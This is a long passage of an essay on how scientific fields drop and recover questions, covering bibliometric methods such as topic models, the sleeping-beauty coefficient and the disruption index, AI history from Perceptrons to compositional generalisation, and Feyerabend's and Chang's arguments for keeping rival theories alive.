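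For much of the twentieth century, cosmologists learned a great deal about the expanding universe from a model that set the cosmological constant to zero. They had not shown that the constant was zero, so they had set aside a question that was still open. The constant returned in the standard model of the late 1990s, where it represents the dark energy that accelerates the expansion.

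## Finding dropped and revived questions in the publication record

Historians found the losses in physics and chemistry by reading, but nobody can read everything a large modern field publishes. Researchers who study science itself therefore count words and citations across thousands or millions of papers. These counts can show when people stopped writing about a question and whether they returned to it, but they reveal much less about why.

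A sensible search has five steps.

1. Define the question. Write it out as a sentence and pick a few papers that clearly address it. "What causes gravity?" will do, but "gravity" would bring in every paper that merely uses Newton's law.
2. Collect the papers. As Kuhn advised, identify the community first, through its journals and conferences, and include its work on every subject.
3. Follow the question's share of the field. For each year, divide the number of papers on the question by the total.
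4. Look for renaming. Search for later names for the same problem, in neighbouring fields as well.
5. Read a sample of papers from before, during and after any fall, including some that the search left out.

In the third step, it is best to plot the number of papers as well as the share. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows topics at five AI conferences and journals from 2017 to 2025. At ACL, a leading conference on computational linguistics, papers on large language models rose to about 445 in 2025. The number of papers on older tasks, such as picking out names in a text, stayed low but steady, so their share fell. Researchers still worked on these tasks, but the newcomers were working on something else. If a question has been lost, the number of papers on it should fall close to zero.

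A slow decline is also normal. *Trends in condensed matter physics* (2012) found that new topics spread within a few years and then take decades to fade. A trend over a short period may be due to chance alone. *LLLMs* (2025) tested trends in ACL papers on the limitations of language models. The share of this work on uncertainty rose from 5 or 6 per cent in mid-2022 to over 10 per cent in late 2024, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.012). The share on hallucination, where a model makes things up, also seemed to be rising, but the evidence was too weak to be sure (p = 0.107).

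### Topic models

A topic model sorts papers by theme without a list of keywords. The best-known kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each paper as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words, each with its own probability. Words such as "vowel", "syllable" and "stress" tend to occur in the same papers, so the program groups them, and a person then labels the group "phonology".

In 2008 Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, applied this method to about 12,500 papers on computational linguistics. They took the idea from Kuhn, reasoning that people in different paradigms use different vocabulary, so a change of words is evidence of a change of ideas. Their program found 100 topics, of which they kept the 36 they considered relevant. They chose starting words by hand for ten more and ran it again. They measured the strength of topic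 z in year y as

p(z|y) = (1/C) Σ p(z|d),

where C is the number of papers that year and p(z|d) is the share of paper d that belongs to the topic. If three papers give 60, 30 and 0 per cent of their words to a topic, its strength is 30 per cent.

Probabilistic methods began to rise in 1988, while research on meaning fell steeply between 1978 and 2001. Since researchers might only have changed their terms, Hall and colleagues added together nine topics on meaning, including newer ones such as identifying the intended sense of a word. The total still fell, then levelled off and perhaps began to recover. This is good evidence that the field turned away from meaning, but it doesn't show whether anyone had answered the old questions.

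Their results on speech recognition are easy to misread. The topic rose sharply in 1989 and dropped after 1994, matching the years of a workshop series that included a lot of speech research. When the series ended, the papers stopped reaching the archive. Speech recognition historically belonged to electrical engineering, so its decline in a linguistics archive did not show that researchers had given it up.

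Newer methods have a language model read the papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) combines this with topic clustering to analyse over 100,000 AI publications. In principle, a language model can recognise a question phrased in unfamiliar words, which a word count cannot. But according to the paper, the model may misread texts, and the data come only from major English-language conferences. In *BackTrend* (2026), a test of spotting trends early, GPT-5.4 found the rise of systems that look up documents before answering, but missed other trends that experts had confirmed. If a language model finds no trace of an old question, someone should still check by hand.

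### Papers that wake up late

Some papers attract little notice for years and then a burst of citations, as Mendel's did. Researchers call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the effect with a "beauty coefficient". Let c_t be a paper's citations in year t after publication, and t_m the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from its citations in the first year to those in the peak year:

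ℓ_t = c₀ + (c_{t_m} − c₀)t/t_m.

The coefficient adds up the yearly gaps between the line and the actual citations, dividing each gap by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were fewer:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t)/max(1, c_t), from t = 0 to t_m.

Suppose a paper receives 0, 0, 1, 0 and 9 citations in its first five years. The line runs through 0, 2.25, 4.5, 6.75 and 9, so the gaps are 0, 2.25, 3.5, 6.75 and 0. The divisor is 1 in the first four years and 9 in the fifth, when the gap is zero, so B is the sum of the gaps, 12.5. A paper whose citations follow the line scores zero, and one that catches on faster scores below zero. The paper "awakens" in the year when its citations are furthest from the line, which here is the fourth year, just before the burst.

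Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22,379,244 papers in Web of Science, a large commercial database. These are some of the highest scores:

| Paper | Published | Awakened | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Patterson, on measuring particle size with X-rays | 1939 | 2004 | 5,923 |
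| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

The scores form a continuous range, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that users therefore still have to choose a cut-off. The scores also depend on whether the citations come from other papers or from patents. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the coefficient both ways for 852,919 papers and found the two scores almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.09.

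About 80 per cent of the thousand or so top sleeping beauties received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A late burst of citations may therefore mean that another field has found a use for a paper, rather than that the original field has returned to its question. The burst can also come long after work on a question has resumed. The paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen awakened in 1994, three decades after Bell had taken up the problem it raised.

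A more serious weakness for studying Kuhn losses is that the coefficient detects slow starts, whereas a lost question was once popular. If a paper receives 10, 0, 0, 0 and 9 citations in successive years, its peak is in the first year, so B is zero despite the obvious revival. If the last figure is 11 instead of 9, the peak moves to the last year and B rises to 31.5. B will also miss any question that nobody has revived yet. It is safer to examine the whole citation curve and use B only to find possible recoveries.

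### The disruption index

Other researchers look for papers that lead a field to leave earlier work behind. The disruption index, also called the CD index, sorts later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only its references. Then

CD = (N_F − N_B)/(N_F + N_B + N_R),

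which runs from −1 to 1. With N_F = 6, N_B = 2 and N_R = 4, the index is 4/12, or 0.33.

A paper should score highly on the disruption index whether it made its field drop old questions or answered them, and a high score may not indicate either. According to *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), Jens Newig and thirteen colleagues found that high scores in the social sciences usually reflect relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other. At best, the index can suggest where to start reading.

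In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported that disruptiveness had fallen steeply since 1945. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) puts the reported drop at around 90 per cent.

Critics think missing references caused most of the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, N_B and N_R are zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. In the example above, all eight papers that cite the work would count towards N_F, and the index would rise from 0.33 to 1. If this happens more often with older papers, the average will seem to fall as record-keeping improves.

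Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a software bug had left 972,161 papers with a score of 1 out of the original charts, though the analysis included them. When these papers were excluded from the analysis, the decline in disruptiveness for papers almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that had a score of 1 and no recorded references in SciSciNet, an open database, and found that 93 of them did cite earlier work.

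Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline survives when they leave out papers without references, with the average paper still falling by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about a fifth of the critics' data was not research but included items such as editorials, obituaries and the Captain Underpants children's books, which have no references. Of the 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, the main source for the original study, and 45 of those had their references there. So the figure of 93 per cent is mainly evidence about SciSciNet. The critics' result for Web of Science doesn't depend on that sample, but they lacked the reference lists for those papers, so they removed every paper with a score of 1, including any whose score was correct.

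*Nature* published a version of the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026. The lead critics' university in Brussels says that almost the entire decline disappears (VUB 2026), but the published critique's title claims only that data errors "can partially drive" it. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the dispute was not yet fully resolved.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) describe a separate problem in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. As reference lists grow longer, a later paper that cites a work is more likely to cite one of its references too, which lowers the work's disruption score even if research has not changed. The Economist reports that, in their reanalysis, disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

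Missing references probably exaggerated the decline, though some of it may well be real. Either way, we can't infer from the decline how many questions scientists dropped. Even Funk, whom Curry quotes, considers citations "kind of far" from the ideas and knowledge researchers would like to measure.

### Errors and remedies

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People stop citing work on a question because they have solved it | Look for an accepted answer in reviews and textbooks |
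| An idea becomes so familiar that nobody cites its source | Search the text for the idea itself |
| The vocabulary changes | Search for old and new names together, and use subject codes |
| The work moves to other journals or conferences | Select papers by subject, wherever they appeared |
| The database is incomplete | Compare it with the publisher's own list, and open some of the original papers |
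| Forum posts and unpublished work are missing | Add archives, letters and interviews |
| The format of papers changes | Read a sample and compare the same parts of each paper |

The error about solved questions is the hardest to avoid, because publication counts can follow the same curve whether a question was solved or neglected. *Mapping the Structure and Evolution of Software Testing Research* (2021) found signs of decline in work on testing programs with random inputs, but rightly did not call the topic dying or solved. Newer, partly random methods had taken over some of its role.

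Ideas that a field has absorbed look like dropped ones in citation data. Physicists rarely cite the *Principia* when they use Newton's law of gravity. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". A text search will still find the law, because people go on using its name.

To handle changes of vocabulary, *BackTrend* searched for each topic together with its paraphrases and merged different names for the same thing. In mathematics, another option is to search by subject codes, which do not depend on an author's choice of words. *The zbMATH Open Knowledge Graph* (2026) uses them to trace how activity in probability and logic changed over the decades. But a code for all of logic is too broad to isolate one question, so it can only narrow the search.

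Tracking a field's work as it moves to other venues requires a fixed definition of the field. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a paper belongs to natural language processing, wherever it was published. The model's judgment is based on all the areas that the main conferences listed between 2015 and 2024, so an old topic still counts even if the conferences no longer list it.

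Gaps in a database are easier to fix if there is a complete list to compare it with. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) started from a collection of about 73,000 papers on computational linguistics, found that some were missing, and added them from the archive's records. Often there is no such list. Web of Science covered only 1.2 per cent of one large set of journals described on a blog by Mounce. Forum posts matter especially for AI alignment, where much of the early discussion took place online. Counting them separately from papers is best, since a short post takes far less work than a paper.

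A change in the format of papers can look like a change in their subject. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Biomedical papers seemed to cover a narrower range of topics over time, largely because their format had become more standardised.

### What the data can settle

Publication data are most useful for the first of the five checks, whether the old field treated a question as legitimate. If many authors wrote about the question in the field's main journals, it was clearly more than a private interest. The data can also settle part of the third check by showing that the field stopped asking the question and whether another specialty kept asking it, but they can't show whether the field had good reasons for stopping.

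For the fourth check, a text search can show whether people still mention the phenomenon. If they don't, that is only weak evidence that they have stopped recognising it, because they may take it for granted. Publication data can help date a recovery for the fifth check, but they can't show how much harm the loss did. They are of little use for the second check, because paper and citation counts, which would have been high for phlogiston in 1770, don't show how good the old answer was.

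## Questions dropped and recovered in artificial intelligence

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to build artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In the symbolic approach, programmers represent knowledge as explicit statements, such as "every dog is a mammal", and write rules for deriving new statements from them. In the connectionist approach, a network of simple units learns from examples, without anyone writing rules for the task. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results, and sends out a signal that depends on the total. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right.

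Symbolic research pushed neural networks aside in the late 1960s, and neural networks displaced most symbolic research in the 2010s.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed a network called the perceptron in the late 1950s. Its input is a grid of points, called the "retina", each of which is on or off. Fixed connections lead from the points to a layer of association units, and connections with adjustable weights lead from those units to an output unit, which fires if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold. Rosenblatt's training procedure was guaranteed to find suitable weights if any existed.

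In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied what no choice of weights could achieve. The simplest example is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the output unit receives inputs x₁ and x₂ directly and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and θ is the threshold. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, fire when either one is on, and stay silent when both are on:

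0 ≤ θ, w₁ > θ, w₂ > θ, and w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no such weights exist.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit's total is 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are.

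Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of active points is odd. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit is connected to every point on the retina. If there are n points and no association unit is connected to more than d of them, then the output unit's total, averaged over all patterns with k active points, is a polynomial in k of degree at most d. This average must be above the threshold when k is odd and not when k is even, so it must cross the threshold n times as k goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree at most d can cross it at most d times, so d must be n.

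They also studied connectedness, or whether all the active points form a single figure. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, deciding this would require some association units to take input from many hundreds of points each. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, gives a simple version of the argument for units that take input from only a small area. It starts with a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at the right end, but making both changes separates them again. No unit takes input from both ends, so if either change alone lifts the total above the threshold, both together must do so too. The perceptron then wrongly classifies the last figure as connected, which is the same contradiction as in the exclusive-or case.

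These theorems apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights and a limited view of the retina. Minsky and Papert had no theorem about training deeper networks. They offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing it an important research problem.

### Why researchers gave up on networks

Olazaran's thesis, which draws on interviews with many of the people involved, shows that research on neural networks began to decline before the book that is often said to have killed it. Researchers already knew the limits of a single layer, and Rosenblatt had repeatedly discussed the difficulty with connectedness. They also knew that hidden units would help, but nobody had found a good way to train them. A group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up around 1966, learned the symbolic programming language LISP and built a mobile robot called Shakey.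 Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University turned to signal processing for antennas and telephones. Rosenblatt continued, but could not get funding for the large machines he wanted, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

By 1969, few people were left to answer Minsky and Papert. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block did so in 1970. He pointed out that people cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not do so either. He also complained that Minsky and Papert had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for the final structure. His second point is stronger, because perceptron researchers had always meant to move on to deeper networks.

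Many people took Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy, and adds that the official history changed after networks revived. Minsky and Papert's own remarks fit this account. In 1981 Minsky was quoted as saying that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those". In 1988, when networks were back in fashion, Papert said that AI researchers had appropriated the book and that more than half of it was favourable to perceptrons.

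Olazaran goes too far in saying that nothing made the criticism of networks intrinsically stronger than the defence. The theorems are correct, and the failure to train hidden layers was a real obstacle, as the researchers themselves said in interviews. But this was a false dissolution, because much of the field behaved as if someone had shown that deeper networks could not learn, and nobody had.

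### Backpropagation as a recovery

The lost question was how a network with hidden layers could learn. In the 1970s only isolated researchers, such as Stephen Grossberg, still worked on neural networks. Then in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised an answer called backpropagation.

The method replaces the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve f, so that a small change in any weight causes only a small change in the output. Calculus then shows how much each weight contributed to the error. Let a_j be the weighted total that unit j receives, and let δ_j be the rate at which the error E changes with a_j. For a hidden unit,

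δ_j = f′(a_j) Σ w_jk δ_k,

where the sum covers every unit k that receives a signal from j, and w_jk is the weight between them. The procedure finds δ for the output units first and works backwards through the layers. It then changes the weight on each connection into unit j by −ηδ_jx, where x is the signal on that connection and η is a small constant. Networks trained this way can learn exclusive-or and parity.

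Minsky and Papert had wondered whether someone would find a powerful theorem for deeper networks, like the one that guaranteed success for the perceptron. Backpropagation had no such guarantee and can settle on poor weights, but it worked well enough for researchers to adopt it. The question was lost for about twenty years, until backpropagation answered it in practice.

Researchers could have found and tested backpropagation much earlier, because it needs only calculus, and learning exclusive-or takes very little computing. Paul Werbos described the method in a 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people in AI noticed. For practical applications, the delay plausibly mattered little because computers were too slow. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt's work at the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a larger machine would have been pointless at the time.

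### The second reversal

Symbolic AI survived the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. It lost its leading position after 2010, when deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, greatly improved image recognition and translation.

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, used citations to trace the alternation between connectionist and symbolic AI. They collected 106,278 publications containing connectionist terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 containing symbolic terms such as "expert system" and "Prolog". Their timeline shows the ratio between the numbers of connectionist and symbolic publications cited in each period. They also mapped the 100 authors most often cited in publications that mention "artificial intelligence", and found two distinct clusters.

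The search terms affect the result. Many of the symbolic terms name techniques from the 1970s and 1980s, so the search probably missed later work with similar aims, such as research on knowledge graphs. The connectionist terms also match engineering papers that merely apply a neural network. The study is good evidence that influence shifted between the camps, but we have to look at particular questions to find out what the field dropped.

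### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot's program includes the facts that a block is red and on the table, and that moving the block to the shelf puts it on the shelf. These facts don't imply that the block is still red after the move. The programmer can add that moving a block leaves its colour unchanged, but nearly every combination of an action and a fact needs a similar statement, so 50 actions and 200 facts could require almost 10,000 statements.

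Symbolic researchers found good answers to the original frame problem before deep learning took over. In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that uses one rule per fact. Under each rule, the fact is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. In the example, 200 rules replace almost 10,000 statements. But the programmer still has to know every action that can affect each fact, which is reasonable for a simple warehouse but not for a busy kitchen.

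Philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, saw a broader problem. People know a vast number of things, so how do they find the few that matter in a given situation without checking them all? We can ask how any system with a great deal of information picks out what is relevant, whether or not it stores that information as separate statements. A defender of neural networks therefore could not dissolve the question by denying that a mind stores its knowledge this way.

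Language models usually do this well in everyday cases, though nobody fully understands how. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, report that models get worse as their input grows, even when they can do each part of the task separately. One remedy is to store the full text elsewhere and show the model only a part at a time. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and language model engineers now work on the broader question, though they seldom call it the frame problem.

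### Why is thought systematic?

Anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and argued that connectionists could not explain it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) explain the argument clearly in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. A symbolic system represents the first sentence as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and the lowercase letters stand for the three people. A system with these parts and a general rule for combining them can also form I(b, c, a). A connectionist network could learn to handle one sentence but not the other.

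Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they objected that nothing about being a network explains why human minds always do.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbolic systems do not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example of a machine that computes with symbols such as "John", "Mary" and "loves". Such a machine might be able to represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that a designer would have to add a special restriction to get this result, so symbolic systems are still systematic by default. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens the explanation, which now depends on the mind having the simpler set of rules.

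AI researchers paid less attention to the question as networks improved, but it did not disappear. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, cite more than a dozen tests of neural networks published between 1994 and 2016, many of them in psychology and cognitive science.

### Testing networks on new combinations

Lake and Baroni brought the question back to mainstream machine learning with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands paired with the actions they stand for. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tried 180 designs in each experiment.

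The best network design got 99.8 per cent of new commands right when the researchers chose the test commands at random. In a harder test, the training commands included "jump" only on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best score on new commands that combined "jump" with other words was 1.2 per cent. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training raised the score to 88.4 per cent, so the networks could learn the pattern but needed far more examples than a person would.

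Even their successes were odd. The networks did well on new commands with "turn left", probably because they had seen the same action in commands such as "walk left". But one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" and failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, warned that SCAN does not always test the kind of generalisation it was designed for. Models that did well on it did not necessarily do well at turning actions back into commands.

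In a second study, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on 100,000 short learning problems. Each problem had its own invented language, so the network had to work out the meanings of words from a few examples and then combine them. On a test of this kind, 25 people answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, and the network 82.4 per cent. A version trained for SCAN solved the "jump" test almost perfectly but failed completely on commands that required longer sequences of actions.

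The longer sequences are also hard for small language models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on SCAN. Rewarding the models for correct final answers, rather than only training them to imitate examples, raised their scores somewhat.

| SCAN test | Recurrent networks, 2017 | Small transformer, 2023 | Small language models, 2026 |
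|---|---|---|---|
| Random new commands | 99.8% | 99.98% | not reported |
| New uses of "turn left" | 90.3% | not reported | 69–79% |
| New uses of "jump" | 1.2% | 99.8% | not reported |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | 0% | 12–23% |

The 2017 figures are the best from many designs, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. The 2026 figures come from models released in 2024, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

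### Where the question stands in 2026

Lake and Baroni say that their 2023 network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They gave the network 100 new queries in the same invented language, changing which words stood for which colours. It was always right on 51 queries, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. It could learn a word that meant repeating something two to eight times, as in its training, but not a word that meant doing so once or nine times. A new network trained without rules that repeat something four times could not reliably handle four repetitions.

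These failures are serious, but they concern one small network, and networks in other recent work generalise better. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes models trained on arithmetic puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the best model solved nearly 70 per cent of puzzles with five numbers and about 40 per cent of those with six. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested language models on grammatical rules from invented languages, and every model showed some sign of following all but the hardest rule. Zhang and colleagues still consider current models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones, even though the models can do some tasks beyond human ability.

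The question of whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways is therefore largely answered. With suitable training they can, though not yet as dependably as one would like. Cognitive scientists kept working on why human thought is systematic, so that question was never lost, and it remains open. Goodale and Mascarenhas are right that good test scores do not answer it. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a similar criticism, that many benchmarks measure a model's behaviour but rely on assumptions about its internal representations.

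Lake and Baroni do begin to explain this by suggesting that people become systematic through practice. Children get better at learning and combining words as they grow. But this explanation would have to show why practice makes everyone systematic about sentences like those about Ann and Bill, whatever examples they heard.

### The return of symbolic tools

Language models increasingly work with symbolic programs. They can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language with a checking program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Proving theorems by machine was one of symbolic AI's first successes. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist proved theorems from a standard work on logic, using rules of thumb supplied by its designers. Now a neural network can suggest the steps instead. The methods for checking proofs were not lost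 during the rise of deep learning, because specialists in logic and software verification continued to develop them.

Symbolic programs can also help networks generalise. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a language model wrote code that divided a long task into pieces and passed each piece to a separate model call. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the same model working without the code improved less. The researchers attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of problem, even when the whole task is new.

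A supporter of Fodor and Pylyshyn could take this as a concession, since explicit symbols do much of the combining. A connectionist could reply that a network wrote the code, and that people also use pencil and paper for long division. That reply is fair, so the success of these tools is weak evidence about how either networks or people think. Symbolic methods have become important in AI again, but the symbolic theory of the mind has not recovered.

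## Keeping rival approaches alive to prevent premature loss

Neural network researchers took about twenty years to return to the question of how hidden layers could learn, and physicists neglected hidden variables for about as long. Some philosophers think fields could avoid such delays by keeping a few people working on approaches that seem to be losing. They argue that the leading approach may be wrong, and that even a weak rival can reveal faults in the leading one.

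### Feyerabend and the jiggling particle

Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who taught at Berkeley at the same time as Kuhn, defended a "principle of proliferation", under which scientists should develop theories that contradict the accepted one, however well confirmed it is. Kuhn thought rivals were useful mainly when a paradigm was already in crisis. Feyerabend replied in a letter of 1961 or 1962 that scientists should consider alternatives "at any time, and not only in a crisis" (quoted in Chang 2024, *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*).

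Feyerabend's main reason for keeping rival theories alive was that some evidence against a theory can be recognized only with the help of a rival. His example was Brownian motion. In 1828 the botanist Robert Brown reported that tiny particles suspended in water never stop jiggling. The water's resistance ought to bring them to rest, so something must keep supplying them with energy. If that energy comes from the heat of the water, the motion contradicts the second law of thermodynamics as physicists then understood it, which said that no engine can run by drawing heat from surroundings that are all at one temperature.

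Proving this directly would require measuring the particle's exact motion and showing that the water lost a matching amount of heat. At room temperature the particle's average energy of motion is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Losing that much heat would cool a cubic millimetre of water by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ degrees, which nobody can measure. Feyerabend concluded that physicists would never have refuted the law by testing the consequences of thermodynamics alone.

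The kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, offered a way around the difficulty. In 1905 Einstein used it to calculate how far collisions with molecules should carry a particle of radius a in time t. Along any one direction, the average squared distance is

⟨x²⟩ = kTt/(3πηa),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature and η the viscosity of the water. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically move about seven times its own width in a minute, and twice as far in four minutes. Anyone with a good microscope and a clock can check this without measuring any heat. Jean Perrin did so between 1908 and 1911, and the prediction was correct. Even Wilhelm Ostwald, a prominent opponent of atoms, then accepted that classical thermodynamics had limits.

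Laymon (1977), in *Feyerabend, Brownian Motion, and the Hiddenness of Refuting Facts*, objected that nobody needed a rival theory to see that Brownian motion refutes the second law. From 1888 the French physicist Louis Gouy had ruled out a series of outside causes and concluded that the motion contradicted the law. Couvalis (1988), in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion*, replied that the law stood until the kinetic theory's predictions were confirmed, because an unknown source of energy might have been driving the particles. That worry was reasonable in 1888, seven years before X-rays were discovered. Sirtes and Oberheim, in *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, add that Gouy firmly believed in atoms and used models suggested by the kinetic theory. His experiments did not persuade the theory's opponents. As late as 1904 Poincaré described the experiments and said there was still no proof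 that the old principles would fail.

The replies are convincing about the history, but Feyerabend's "never" is too strong. Gouy's results were some evidence against the law, whatever led him to look for them. The example also gives limited support for protecting losing approaches, because the kinetic theory had many able supporters and was not close to disappearing. Bell's theorem is a better example, because Bohm's theory, which most physicists ignored, led to a new test of quantum mechanics.

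### Tolerating rivals and engaging with them

Hasok Chang wants scientists to cultivate several "systems of practice" in each field, and distinguishes two ways of doing so. Under tolerant pluralism, each group pursues its own system and leaves the others alone. This gives the field some protection if one system fails, and different systems can serve different purposes, as classical and quantum mechanics do now. Under interactive pluralism, the groups also compete, borrow from one another and sometimes combine their results. Lavoisier, for example, borrowed Priestley's experiments and reinterpreted them.

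Tolerance is compatible with much of what Kuhn valued, because a group can still be as single-minded as he wished, provided it cannot shut the others down. Chang argues that such a group needs protection and autonomy, not control of the whole field. Interaction is more demanding, because scientists who are sure their own system is best must still consider the others worth engaging with. Chang still prefers it, and cites Feyerabend's point that special relativity came from the tension between Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Newton's mechanics.

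Scientists may not find tolerance easy. Ross (2025) studied the biologists who combined genetics with Darwin's theory between about 1920 and 1950, including Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, and found that their differences of approach caused friction and conflict. This is a problem for tolerant pluralism as a description of science, but less of a problem for interactive pluralism, because arguing is a form of interaction.

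Chang's main historical case is phlogiston. He thinks chemists in the 1780s had no clear reason to prefer oxygen overall, so they should have kept both systems. Kusch (2015) reports in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* that Chang expects the study of energy and electricity would then have progressed much faster. Chang also suggests that phlogiston theories might have helped nineteenth-century scientists discover cathode rays, radioactivity and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

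### Kusch's objections

Martin Kusch sympathises with pluralism but thinks the phlogiston case does not support it. He complains, among other things, that Chang repeats the phlogiston chemists' own propaganda, in which modest amateurs with cheap equipment faced a rich and ruthless Lavoisier. But Henry Cavendish and Richard Kirwan were also extremely rich, and a wealthy earl supported Priestley, whose laboratory was valued at £600 in 1793. By the mid-1770s Priestley agreed that weighing should decide what substances are made of, but he never got stable results. The correction is fair, although a theory's merits do not depend on its supporters' manners or income.

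A more damaging objection is that there was no single phlogiston system to preserve. Kirwan identified phlogiston with hydrogen, a gas that chemists could collect and weigh, while Cavendish came to think that hydrogen also contained water. Chang usually treats phlogiston as a weightless fluid, which makes it look more like a forerunner of the electron but conflicts with what these leading chemists believed. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, but they didn't agree on what either was. Martinus van Marum, the most respected expert on the connection, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Chemists would have gotten the benefits Chang describes only if they had kept the right version of phlogiston and developed it in the right direction.

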